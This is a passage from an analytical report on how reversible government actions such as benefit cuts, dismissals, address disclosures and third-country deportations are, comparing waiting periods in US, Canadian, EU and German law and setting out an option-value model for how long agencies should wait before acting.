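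The home-care example comes from Arkansas. *Administration by algorithm* (Bannister and Connolly, 2020) describes a disabled woman who, according to a nurse's assessment in 2008, needed 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 the state's software allotted her 32. The program had done lasting damage to many people's lives by the time a legal challenge to it succeeded. Arkansas could restore the missing 24 hours a week from then on, but it could not make up the care already missed, which came to 1,248 hours for each year of the cut.

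### Why the field is a poor guide

Payments, personnel, data and enforcement each include actions in all three grades. Checking every payment lightly and every enforcement action closely would therefore misdirect some of the effort. A removal order that officials can still cancel would get more scrutiny than a cut in home care that nobody can make up for.

US courts already sort these actions by field to some extent, because they usually treat lost money and lost pay as repairable. This approach treats a household without reserves the same as a university with savings.

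### How grades fall

Most actions near the top of the table later drop to a lower grade. The next table lists the events at which this happens for four of them.

| Action | Reversible until | Reversible at a cost until |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | The banks' five-day window closes | The recipient has spent it and has nothing else to collect |
| Dismissal | The agency fills or abolishes the post | The worker dies or can no longer work |
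| Disclosure of an address | The agency sends it | Someone acts on it |
| Removal from the country | The plane leaves | The person dies or nobody can find them |

An action's grade falls when particular events occur, so those events matter more than the number of days that pass. Some of them are the agency's own acts, such as sharing a file or sending a plane, and it knows when they are coming. But it rarely knows when a recipient spends the last of an overpayment.

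How far some actions can be undone hardly changes over time. A state that received too much money can still repay it years later, and agencies could have corrected the false reason in fired workers' files at any time. A fingerprint leak can never be undone. Delay matters most for dismissals, stopped benefits and removals, where the government can restore a great deal in the first weeks but much less after a year.

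### The objection that every act is irreversible

Any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough, because nothing else can then happen at that time and place. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. A ranking needs a broader description, because this one would give a late payment and a death the same grade.

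Sunstein replies that people who worry about irreversible harm mean only a lasting change for the worse that is large enough to matter. That fairly describes how people use the word, but it makes irreversibility depend on seriousness, and the two are easier to judge separately.

How far a government action can be undone depends on what it took. If a benefit arrives a week late, the agency can make up for the delay with interest, and the recipient still had the use of that week. A person held overnight in a cell lost the use of that night, which the agency can't return. Lost time therefore counts against an action when the action took away someone's use of that time, as detention does, or when it delayed a service needed at a particular hour, such as home care.

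Dismissal falls in between. A fired biologist can use her time as she likes, but not for the work she had planned. This is one reason why even full back pay only partly undoes a year's dismissal.

Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible, because in practice the question is usually how much restoration would cost. The three grades divide a continuous scale, and people can reasonably disagree about cases near the boundaries.

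### Lost options and losses that money cannot match

Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversible loss. One is a lost option. His example comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 compared preserving a redwood forest with clearing it for timber. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still log it next year, but one who clears it cannot undo that choice. An owner who expects to learn more about the forest's value should therefore be willing to give up something to keep the option open.

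Agencies can often expect an audit, a hearing or a court ruling to show soon whether they were right. The IRS could have held ICE's request for a month and still sent the addresses, but once it had sent them, it could no longer withhold them.

Options can also disappear because officials become committed to what they have started. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on the law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer thought that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to stop one they have just begun. Similarly, an agency is less likely to reverse a mass layoff once it has reorganized around it, even if it could in principle recreate every post.

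The other meaning is a loss that money cannot make up for. People will pay only a limited amount to protect a species of tiger, so they do not value it infinitely, but they do not regard the money as a substitute for the tigers. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, later applied both ideas to court orders. Comparative Patent Remedies (2018), a law blog, quotes his further point that judges may not know, at the time or later, what a loss is worth in money.

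A loss that money can't replace is a different problem from a loss whose amount nobody knows. If a wrongful debt led to a child's removal from home, no sum would replace the years apart. When a scholar loses a fellowship because it depended on an NEH grant, the loss is closer to a financial one, but nobody can calculate it because nobody knows what the fellowship year would have led to.

The five tests mostly measure which options are lost. If a thief has spent a stolen benefit, that money may be gone permanently, but any other dollars would replace it. The government can often bring back a person it has removed abroad, but no payment makes up for months spent in hiding. A removal is easier to undo than a fingerprint leak, but the person removed may well have suffered more.

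### Whether courts' own test can supply a ranking

Court decisions may be a worse source for this ranking than a new table, even though judges have been sorting harms into reparable and irreparable for centuries. Under the irreparable injury rule, a court does not order someone to act or stop acting if awarding money afterward would be an adequate remedy. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1990) that this rule no longer does what it appears to do. For a book with the same title, he surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that the rule almost never affects their results. He found that when judges refuse an order, their real reasons concern the interests of the defendant or the legal system.

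Several cases described earlier fit his argument. The nonprofits that sued over the probationary firings lost their court order because they lacked standing, and the states that sued over teacher-training grants had probably gone to the wrong court. Neither result depended mainly on whether anyone could repair the loss.

Other cases do not fit Laycock's conclusion. Jeanne Murray lost in the Supreme Court largely because she could recover back pay, and New York City failed to get its $80 million back quickly because the judge saw no strong case for irreparable harm. Both were asking for temporary orders, and his conclusion applies less well to those. He accepted that judges are more likely to make mistakes when they act early, without full arguments or time to reflect. That is a good reason to require more proof of harm at that stage than after a trial, and most disputes over automated or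 mass government actions have been fought there.

Supreme Court decisions have also gone against Laycock's view. In *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, Bray (2015) counted eleven cases since 1999, including *Nken v. Holder*, that reinforced the requirement to show that money would not be enough. But in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, Bray (2025) wrote that early orders increasingly depend only on which side is likely to win.

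A finding of irreparable harm is therefore weak evidence that the harm can't be undone. *Nken* is the clearest example, because it overstated how easily deported people can return. Records of actual returns, refunds and reinstatements are better evidence, and the grades above rely on them where they exist.

### Severity and scale

An irreversible harm can be trivial. Sunstein's example is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which nobody takes special measures to protect. Suppose police wrongly stop a driver for 20 minutes because a camera misread her license plate. Nobody can return the 20 minutes, so the stop ranks in the same grade as a killing for reversibility. Stopping a family's $900 benefit for two months and then paying it back is more reversible, but most people would much rather be stopped for 20 minutes.

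The comparison also depends on how many people are affected. If the camera system causes 100,000 such stops, drivers lose a total of about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years. That may justify fixing the cameras before anything else, even though no single driver was badly harmed.

A ranking by reversibility cannot show any of this, so an agency needs to record separately how many people are affected and how much each is harmed. Sunstein's earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) likewise proposed one principle of precaution for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Courts have not always distinguished the two. Boudreaux, a critic of the Supreme Court's current test for permanent injunctions, notes that some judges take "irreparable" to mean "significant", which he considers unwise. Such a judge may refuse to protect someone from a small permanent loss that an order could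 have prevented with almost no burden.

Bannister and Connolly, by contrast, rank algorithmic decisions roughly by severity, from targeted advertisements to jail sentences and the removal of children into care. They also ask whether people can see and understand how the algorithm works, but not whether anyone can reverse its decisions. On their list, a decision about a job interview has less impact than one about a social security payment. That may be right about severity, but the interview decision may be harder to undo, because an agency can still make a missed payment a month later, when the employer may have hired someone else.

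Scale adds work, but a large batch can still be easier to correct than a single case because it attracts lawyers. More than 1,400 grant recipients benefited from Judge McMahon's order, while a scholar with one canceled grant might not have been able to afford a lawsuit.

### Loss to the state and loss to the person

The table grades losses to the person affected, but a judge asked to pause an action also has to consider what the government loses if the pause proves wrong. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, proposes that before judgment a court should count only harm to either side that a final judgment could not repair. In his view, the main purpose of an early order is to make sure the court can still give an effective remedy at the end. If a rival publishes a company's trade secret before the court rules, for example, the company gains very little by winning.

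Bray would also exclude the cost to a defendant of simply obeying the law. He points out that a bond, which one side posts to cover the other's losses, can make an otherwise irreparable loss reparable. If the states in *Department of Education v. California* had posted a bond or promised to repay the money, the government would have had little basis for claiming that it could not recover the grants.

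The table's order changes when actions are ranked by the state's losses. An agency wrongly blocked from disclosing addresses can send them later. If a judge wrongly pauses a removal, ICE can usually still deport the person, unless she disappears. The state's permanent losses come mostly from payments that are never repaid, which are no loss to the recipients. Lethal force is the exception, because a mistaken strike kills someone and a mistaken pause may let an armed enemy kill others.

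The government sometimes claims a broader harm. In 2012, when Chief Justice John Roberts let Maryland continue collecting DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, he wrote that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court stops it from carrying out its laws. In *Trump v. Cook*, Justice Barrett reasoned similarly about the president's power to remove officials. This argument has some merit, since a policy that courts suspend for two years loses half of a four-year presidential term.

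But harm defined in this way is the same for a canceled grant as for a deportation, so it cannot help rank them. It also requires no evidence. An essay in a student law review, HULR's *Irreparable Harm or Institutional Convenience*, argues that if the Supreme Court accepts such claims without facts, administrations have good reason to bypass the lower courts and ask the Court for emergency orders.

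Plaintiffs have a similar shortcut. Most federal appeals courts presume irreparable injury in constitutional cases, according to DiSarro (2012). A court that follows this presumption need not distinguish a one-week suspension of a grant over the recipient's views from a year of unlawful detention. Both shortcuts let judges avoid the difficult factual question of what each side will be unable to get back. Justice Jackson asked that question about the teacher-training grants, and the answer favored the grantees.

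### The Canadian and European scales

Canada's four levels combine reversibility with duration. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 wording, Level II decisions often have impacts that are "likely reversible and short-term", and Level III decisions have impacts that "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing". But duration and reversibility do not always go together. A night in a cell is brief and irreversible, which matches none of the four descriptions. A debt that officials pursue for ten years and then cancel with a full refund lasts a long time, but the money is easy to return.

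The level also determines who must approve the system. A department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, must approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV systems. A system that causes brief but irreversible harm could therefore receive less scrutiny than it should.

In its October 2025 instructions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. For the question about reversibility, this presumably means scoring an impact as easy to undo if nobody has checked whether it is.

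Departments can also deduct 15% from their risk score if they earn at least 80% of the available points for precautions such as consultation, data checks and audit trails. A system that scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, is in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or 45%, and falls to Level II, where the software may decide alone. Audit trails deserve some credit because they help staff find and correct mistakes. Consulting more people before launch may prevent errors, but it does not help to undo them.

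The EU takes the opposite approach to unknown effects. Under Article 7(2)(i) of the AI Act, the European Commission can never count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, so an agency gains nothing by failing to examine whether the harm can be reversed. The disadvantage is that evidence of easy reversal cannot change the classification either, even for a student record that ICE restored within weeks.

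Article 7 separates different kinds of harm better than the Canadian scale does. Another of its eleven criteria covers how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect, so the Commission does not have to infer severity from reversibility. The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law provides effective redress, not counting claims for damages. This exclusion is close to the distinction between restoration and compensation, because a right to sue for money does not make an action easier to undo.

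Both scales classify whole systems or uses of AI before anyone knows how a particular mistake will turn out. The same benefits program can wrongly stop one payment that staff restore by evening and another whose loss goes unnoticed for two years, and either scale would put both errors in the same class. A better scale would start from the EU's cautious presumption and lower the grade only for errors that an agency has shown it can catch and reverse in time. The US health department could show this for mistaken layoff notices that have not yet taken effect, but not for dismissals that have lasted a year.

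## Waiting periods in current law, compared with the ranking

Some legal rules already make governments wait longer before actions that are hard to undo. Others allow shorter waits for such actions, and some of the shortest in US law now come before the government removes people to other countries.

### Notice before removal to a Salvadoran prison

In April 2025 the US government was preparing to remove more Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, the wartime law it had used to send 137 men to the CECOT prison. On April 7 the Supreme Court (2025) ruled in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that the government must give people detained under the Act notice within a reasonable time, so that they could file for habeas corpus before removal. All nine justices agreed on this, but the Court did not say how long that was.

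Ten days later, detainees in northern Texas reported that officers had given them removal notices and told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow". According to the Supreme Court's *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), their lawyers asked a district judge for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on April 18 and appealed 14 and a half hours later, when the judge had still not ruled. The government promised to remove nobody that day but reserved the right to begin removals after midnight. The Supreme Court barred the removals eight minutes before midnight in Texas. Evidence the Court received later suggested that officials had already taken detainees to an airport and brought them back.

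On May 16 the Court held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to contest the removal, was inadequate. A detainee needs enough time to contact a lawyer and file a petition. The Court's reasoning depended partly on whether a removal could be undone. The government had said in another case that it could not bring back a man it had mistakenly deported to a prison in El Salvador, and the Court concluded that the detainees' interests were "accordingly particularly weighty".

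The government brought that man, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, back three weeks later. It had overstated how reliably it could return people in *Nken v. Holder*, and in his case it understated its ability to do so. A court that relies on the government's claims about returns to set a waiting period can therefore make it too short or too long.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He thought the Court had no jurisdiction, because the district judge had been working quickly and had seen little evidence that anyone was about to be removed.

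The Court left the exact length of notice to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The government had said that 12 hours would be enough, while Judge Stephanie Haines, who thought the deportations could be lawful, ordered 21 days, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to resume quick deportations of Venezuelans*. The ACLU (2025), representing the detainees, asked for at least 30 days. In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025) accepted the government's updated notice, which gives seven days according to Casemine, a legal research site.

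The full court then vacated the panel's opinion and reheard the case. After the hearing, the Fifth Circuit (2026) learned that the government had removed all three named petitioners under ordinary immigration law, which the Supreme Court had allowed. In August 2026 it declined to add new representatives for the group and dismissed the appeal, according to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Dismisses Venezuelans’ Removal Appeal After Update* (2026). It never decided how much notice was due, which the Supreme Court had asked it to determine fifteen months earlier.

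### Welfare and disability benefits

The Supreme Court linked waiting to reversibility in two cases about benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because a mistake could leave them with nothing to live on while they waited for it to be corrected.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. Those benefits did not depend on financial need, and anyone who won would receive full back payments. Treating them differently from need-based benefits was reasonable on average, but George Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure after his payments stopped, as Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent.

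### Automatic pauses in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, requires them to pause some expulsions while an appeal is decided, but not others. *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012) concerned a young Brazilian who had lived in French Guiana, a French territory in South America, since he was seven. Police stopped him at a road check in January 2007, and he could not show a residence permit. The next afternoon he asked a court to suspend his removal. Officials removed him to Brazil about 50 minutes later, and the court then dismissed his request because he had already gone.

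The European court found that France had denied him an effective remedy. If an expulsion would expose someone to a real risk of death or torture, it said, a challenge must pause the expulsion automatically. If the complaint concerns family life, the pause need not be automatic, but the person must have a real chance to get a court to examine the case before the expulsion.

This distinction largely matches what can be undone. De Souza Ribeiro came back illegally that August, a French court annulled the removal order in October, and he received a residence permit in 2009. None of this would have been possible for someone killed after expulsion. But the rule is less convincing for a parent with a small child, who may be able to return but cannot recover the years apart.

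The European Union's new asylum rules have applied since June 12, 2026. By default, rejected applicants may stay until a court decides their appeal. Several groups lose that right, including people whose claims went through an accelerated or border procedure. They have at least five days to ask a court for permission to stay, and the government generally may not remove them until the court answers. A 2026 amendment also removed this right from most people whom a country rejects because it considers another country safe for them.

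These exceptions depend mainly on how weak a claim looks and which procedure officials used, and hardly at all on whether a mistaken removal can be reversed. A person wrongly placed in the accelerated procedure faces the same danger at home as one whose claim officials examined at length.

German administrative law covers a much wider range of decisions. Under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, most official acts stop having effect once someone formally objects or sues. An owner who contests an order to demolish his garage can normally leave it standing until the case is over. But people must pay taxes, fees and other public charges while contesting them, since the office can refund the money if it loses. Even then, the office should suspend collection if there are serious doubts that the demand is legal or if collection would cause undue hardship.

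Other exceptions are based on urgency. Police orders that cannot wait take effect at once, and an authority can order immediate enforcement of other acts if it gives written reasons, although a court can restore the pause. The exception for basic income support is harder to defend. Under a separate law, an objection does not pause a cut to these payments, so people with very little money must live on less during the dispute.

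### How long US agencies must wait

The United States has no general rule like section 80. Each program has its own waiting period. The table compares eight actions, and its last column gives each action's grade if a mistake lasts a year.

| Action | Minimum wait | Does an objection pause it? | Grade after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting extra tax that the IRS says someone owes | 90 days | Yes, if the taxpayer goes to the Tax Court | Reversible |
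| Laying off a federal employee | 60 days, or 30 in unforeseeable circumstances | No | Reversible at a cost |
| Dismissing a probationary employee | None | No | Reversible at a cost |
| Cutting a benefit after a computer match | The program's own response period, or 30 days if it has none | Depends on the program | Reversible at a cost |
| Cutting home care paid for by Medicaid | Generally 10 days | Usually, if the person asks for a hearing before the cut | Irreversible |
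| Removing voters from the rolls in bulk | Not allowed in the 90 days before a federal election | Not needed in that period | Irreversible for anyone who missed a vote |
| Sending a taxpayer's address to another agency | None for the taxpayer | No | Reversible at a cost |
| Removing someone to a third country | None if the US accepts that country's assurances, otherwise 24 hours, or 6 if urgent | Only for a brief screening | Reversible at a cost, or irreversible if the person dies |

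Waiting periods match the ranking least at its two ends. The IRS must wait three months before collecting a disputed tax that it could easily refund, while ICE may not have to wait before sending someone to a country they have never been to.

The length of a waiting period, however, is a poor measure of how well it protects people. A federal employee has 60 days to prepare for a layoff, but an appeal does not delay the layoff. A Medicaid patient has only ten days, but if she requests a hearing in time, her care usually continues until the hearing officer decides. The ten-day rule protects much better against a mistaken cut, because someone checks the decision before the patient loses care. But a state may charge her for the extra care if she loses, which may discourage people from requesting a hearing.

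The rule on computer matches deals most directly with software. Congress passed it in 1988 to cover agencies that compare computer files to find people who should not be receiving federal benefits. Before acting on a match, the agency must generally verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to respond. For example, if a match links a woman to a bank account with $5,000 in it, the agency must check that the account is hers before it stops her benefit.

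The 30-day waiting period applies only when a program's own rules don't set a different response time, such as ten days. The waiting-period rule also covers only matches about federal benefits or the government's own personnel and payroll records, so it did not apply when the IRS compared 1.28 million names with its files for ICE. That disclosure was harder to undo than a benefit cut, and the only advance notice in such cases now comes from the order that the D.C. Circuit upheld in September 2026.

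The voter rule fits the ranking best. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 bars most states from removing ineligible voters through a systematic program in the last 90 days before a federal election. States can still act on individual cases and remove people who have died or asked to leave the rolls. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied the rule to Florida, which had used a federal immigration database to look for noncitizens. The court reasoned that voters wrongly removed just before an election would probably not be able to correct the mistake in time.

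The 90-day period is counted back from the election, after which correcting a mistaken removal is useless. A voter removed by mistake in March can register again by November, while one removed in late October may lose her vote. But in October 2024 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to remove about 1,600 people from its rolls, even though a lower court had found that the program broke the 90-day rule.

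### Removal to a third country

ICE's waiting periods come from a 2025 memo to its employees, *Third Country Removals Following the Supreme Court’s Order*. A third country is one that a person's removal order does not name. If that country has promised not to persecute or torture people whom the United States sends there, and the State Department believes the promise, ICE may remove the person "without the need for further procedures", including notice.

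In other cases an officer gives the person a written notice naming the country and reads it to her in a language she understands. ICE then generally waits at least 24 hours before removing her. In urgent circumstances it can shorten the wait to six hours if a senior government lawyer approves and she has a reasonable chance to speak to an attorney. The Congressional Research Service's *Immigration Removals to Third Countries* (2026) notes that the memo does not define urgent circumstances.

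Officers do not ask whether the person is afraid to go. Suppose an officer gives a woman a notice at nine on Monday morning saying that ICE will send her to Eswatini. If she does not say she is afraid by nine on Tuesday, ICE can remove her. If she does, another agency generally screens her within 24 hours, and she must show that she would more likely than not face torture there, or persecution on certain grounds. If she fails, ICE can remove her on Wednesday, two days after she got the notice.

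Judge Brian Murphy of Massachusetts had required much more. In April 2025, in the class action *D.V.D.*, he ordered the government to give written notice and a meaningful chance to seek protection from torture. The next month, when ICE tried to send a group of men to South Sudan, he said officers should screen them for fear, let them see a lawyer and give them at least ten days to challenge the removal, according to The Spokesman-Review.

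On June 23 the Supreme Court suspended his order without giving reasons, in the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D* (2025). "In matters of life and death, it is best to proceed with caution," Justice Sotomayor wrote in a dissent that Justices Kagan and Jackson joined. ICE issued its memo 16 days later. Only eight weeks earlier, the same Court had found about 24 hours' notice inadequate in *A.A.R.P.*

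The Venezuelans in *A.A.R.P.* had not been able to answer the accusation that they belonged to a gang. The people in *D.V.D.* already had final removal orders, but they had not been heard on the danger in the new country, which notice would let them raise.

Murphy set the whole policy aside in February 2026, but an appeals court let it continue while the government appealed. That court ruled unanimously against the policy on September 18 (ABC News, *Appeals court rejects swift deportation of immigrants to third countries*, 2026). It upheld Murphy's declaration that people have a right to meaningful notice and a chance to seek protection, according to *First Circuit Affirms District Court, Strikes Down DHS’ Third-Country Removal Policy* (2026), a statement by Human Rights First, one of the groups that brought the case. The court ended its pause on Murphy's ruling on September 23, which blocked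 the policy, according to journalist Chris Geidner (2026).

The block lasted six days. In its *Order List* (2026) for September 29, the Supreme Court suspended Murphy's judgment and took the case, over the dissent of the same three justices. The Court scheduled argument for December 9. It will also consider whether Murphy had jurisdiction and whether he could set the policy aside for everyone, so it could decide the case without ruling on notice.

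The removals have continued. The Congressional Research Service reports that two advocacy groups estimated the government had removed more than 21,000 people to third countries by August 2026. US officials now put the number at 25,000 or more.

A 24-hour wait can also fail to prevent a second removal. *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations* (Rahman, 2026) describes the case of Moussa Diawara, who had lived in the United States for about 25 years. An immigration judge had barred his removal to Mali, so the government sent him to Ghana instead. He said officials there put him on a flight to Mali within five days. DHS said Ghana had given assurances for his safety, and it questioned whether his fears were credible.

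### Why the waits do not match

Part of the explanation is who benefits from each rule. Taxpayers and voters are numerous, and federal employees have unions, which also receive the 60-day layoff notice. Noncitizens cannot vote, and those in detention often have no lawyer. This does not fully explain why probationary employees, who are mostly citizens, also have no minimum notice.

History probably explains more. Congress usually added a waiting period in response to a particular problem, and nobody compared the periods with each other. In 1924 it created the body that became the Tax Court so that people could dispute a tax before paying it. It wrote the 60-day layoff rule into law in 1992, when the Pentagon was shrinking after the Cold War.

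The law sets no waiting period for third-country removals, apparently because claims for protection were expected to come up earlier, at the immigration hearing. An immigration judge must tell a person which country the government intends to send her to and identify any alternatives, according to the National Immigration Litigation Alliance's *Opposition to Application to Stay*, a brief for the deportees. The person can then ask at the hearing for protection from removal to each country. This works if the government sticks to the countries the judge named. The United States used to send people to third countries far less often, so the gap mattered less.

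Urgency also justifies some short waits. Police cannot wait ten days before stopping a gunman, and the German exception for police orders reflects this. But most people facing removal to a third country are already in custody and unlikely to disappear during the wait, so urgency alone is a weak reason for a 24-hour limit.

Foreign affairs is the explanation with the most legal force. In *Munaf v. Geren* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let judges second-guess the government's view that Iraqi officials would not torture two US citizens whom American forces held in Iraq. A year later the D.C. Circuit relied on that decision to cancel orders requiring 30 days' notice before the government moved certain Guantánamo detainees abroad. The same reasoning supports ICE's practice of giving no notice where it has a foreign government's promise. A promise that is reliable for most people may still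 be wrong for one person, particularly if the receiving country sends her on to the place she fled.

### The government's case for short notice

The government points out that everyone covered by the memo already has a final removal order. It says third-country removals are essential because some people's own countries refuse to take them back, and judges have barred the return of others. Some have serious criminal records. The Supreme Court has generally limited detention after a final order to six months, so if a removal takes too long, ICE may have to release the person. Officials also argue that these removals deter illegal migration and encourage people to leave on their own.

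In the Alien Enemies Act cases, the government called it "critical" to remove alleged gang members quickly. It now argues that judges have virtually no role in policing third-country removals, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Supreme Court Hears Third-Country Deportation Case* (2026).

The detention limit is the most serious of these points, because a delay could mean releasing someone dangerous. But ten days is about 5% of six months. ICE could also give notice while it arranges the flight, so much of the waiting period would overlap with time it needs anyway. The deportees argue in their brief that Murphy's judgment neither requires ICE to release anyone nor prohibits removals to third countries, and that the government can avoid delay by giving notice on time.

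The government's lawyers seem to have accepted a duty of this kind before. The Northwest Immigrant Rights Project (2025), which represents the deportees, told the Supreme Court in a June 2025 brief that the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases there, had twice acknowledged what the government must provide before such a removal. The office did so most recently in March 2025, about two months before the government asked the Court to suspend Murphy's order.

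Waiting also harms the people it protects. If 25,000 people each spent ten more days in detention, they would lose about 685 years in total, and nobody could give that time back. Letting people waive the wait would reduce this loss, since those with no fear of the destination could leave at once.

The case of an Egyptian man known as A.M.A.S. suggests that the government would sometimes lose little time by giving notice before a removal. An immigration judge barred his removal to Egypt in 2025 because he would probably be tortured there. ICE kept him in detention and removed him to Equatorial Guinea on April 28, 2026. It had held him for nearly four months that year, so it could have given him ten days' notice, or even 30, without delaying the flight. Judge Susan Graber wrote that he had no opportunity to challenge the choice of country, and that since his arrival guards had repeatedly beaten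 him and deprived him of food and water.

A federal judge in Arizona ordered the government to bring back a man it had deported so that he could contest the destination. In November, a Ninth Circuit majority suspended that order during the government's appeal in *A.M.A.S. v. Mullin* (2026). The majority found that the *Nken* factors for a stay favored the government but did not explain why. Judge Graber dissented and would have let the judge order the government to help him return, because he was asking only for the hearing he should have had before the flight.

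## Working out how strong a delay should be

Congress, courts and agencies set the waiting periods in current law one at a time, so comparing them does not show how long a wait ought to be. The case for making an agency wait at all rests on four claims:

1. Some government actions are mistakes.
2. If an action waits before it takes effect, someone will find some of the mistakes in time.
3. Finding a mistake early saves only the harm that the agency could not repair later, plus the cost of repairing the rest.
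4. Waiting has a cost of its own.

If all four are true, an agency should wait as long as each extra day saves more than it costs.

Mistakes are easy to document. Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong 85% of the time, and people make many errors too. According to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), nearly half of food-aid denials in 2022 either resulted from a human official's wrong decision or came without proper notice. We can be less sure that anyone will find a mistake during the wait, because that depends on who is looking. Reversibility matters because it determines whether a mistake can be repaired afterwards. A state that receives $10 million by mistake can return it, so the size of the payment alone does not justify a long wait.

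### Option value

The idea that postponing an irreversible decision can be worthwhile comes from two 1974 economics papers. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about the redwood forest that its owner could still log next year. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk.

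Suppose an agency is considering an action that can't be undone. The action gains $100 if the agency is right, which it is 95% of the time, and loses $1,000 if it is wrong. Acting at once gains $45 on average, which is better than not acting. But if a check costing $10 would find every mistake, the agency could cancel the wrong actions and gain $85 on average. The extra $40 is the *option value*, the gain from keeping the choice open until the agency knows more.

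The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on weighing the costs and benefits of environmental policy, lists the conditions for such a gain. The outcome must be uncertain, the action must be irreversible and waiting must bring new information. In the example, a check that found nothing would leave the agency with $35, less than it would gain by acting at once. If the agency could undo any mistake for $5, it would gain $94.75 on average by acting at once, and the $10 check would not be worth buying.

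Henry's result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, which include most actions against one person, such as a deportation. The size of the option value is a separate question. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, it mattered much less than valuing the forest properly. An agency that has never estimated how much its mistakes harm people should probably do that first.

### The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

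US courts weigh similar things when they decide whether the Constitution requires a hearing before the government acts. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the disability benefits case. Courts consider the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk. They also consider the government's interest, including the expense of the safeguard.

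The Court also looked at how long a mistake would last. A person who wanted a hearing waited more than a year after payments stopped for the decision. The Court weighed this against the cost of extra hearings and of paying ineligible people in the meantime, and warned that this money "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

The two sides offered error rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had pursued an appeal to a hearing. Officials or judges later reversed 12.2% of all decisions against claimants. About three-quarters of these reversals came at the first stage, when the state agency reviewed the file again, typically after a two-month wait. The government reached 3.3% by leaving out these early reversals.

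Leaving them out treats a two-month mistake as no mistake. That was roughly right for many families. According to a footnote in the opinion, the typical disabled worker's family in 1965 had an income of $2,836 a year and $940 in cash and other liquid assets, about four months' income. Half had less than $940 in such assets, and few could have lasted the year that a hearing took.

Martin and colleagues apply *Mathews* to government AI. They object to rules that impose the same safeguards on every system affecting people's rights, because risk varies more within a field such as benefits than between fields. They would match scrutiny to how independently the software acts, from a program that only turns scanned forms into text to one that decides claims alone. Independence is a good guide to whether a person will notice a mistake but a poorer guide to the harm, since a program that stops a payment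 alone may do less lasting damage than one that advises an official to cut home care.

### A model of the waiting period

*Mathews* lists the factors judges should weigh but does not give a number of days. The model below does, but it is this report's own illustration and its figures are invented.

Let *p* be the share of actions that are mistakes, and *r* the share of the remaining mistakes that someone finds each day. Let *D* be the cost of a mistake that takes effect, which is the harm nobody can repair plus the cost of repairing the rest. Let *c* be the cost of delaying one action by one day. If each day catches the same share of the mistakes that are left, a fraction e^(−rT) remains after *T* days. The expected loss per action is then:

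**Loss = p · D · e^(−rT) + c · T**

The first term is the harm from mistakes that nobody has caught, and it shrinks with time. The second is the cost of waiting, which grows. On any given day, waiting one more day saves about r · p · D · e^(−rT) and costs *c*. The saving is largest at the start and then falls, so the agency should act when the two are equal:

**Best wait = ln(r · p · D / c) / r**

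If r · p · D is no more than *c*, the first day of waiting costs at least as much as it saves, and the agency should act at once. The table uses an error rate of 5%, a 10% daily chance of finding each remaining mistake, and a waiting cost of $5 a day.

| Cost of a mistake (D) | Best wait | Mistakes caught | Expected loss with no wait | Expected loss with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | None | $50 | $50 |
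| $10,000 | 23 days | 90% | $500 | $165 |
| $100,000 | 46 days | 99% | $5,000 | $280 |
| $1,000,000 | 69 days | 99.9% | $50,000 | $395 |

Software engineers have long used the same mathematics to decide how long to test a program before releasing it. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes the rule, which Goel and Okumoto developed. In place of *D*, it uses the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before. Under this rule too, the best choice is not to test if delay costs too much, and never to use the program if faults after release are costly enough.

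The model also applies to the stop-payment run from the beginning of this report, with its $900 monthly benefit and 3% error rate. If the agency keeps paying during a wait and recovers nothing, it loses about $29 a day per account to people who are not entitled to benefits. With the same 10% chance of finding a mistake each day, a wait is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop does more than $9,700 of lasting harm. A family that loses its home could easily lose that much, while a recipient with savings would lose very little. This distinction is close to the one the U.S. Supreme Court drew between welfare and disability benefits.

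### Finding mistakes faster

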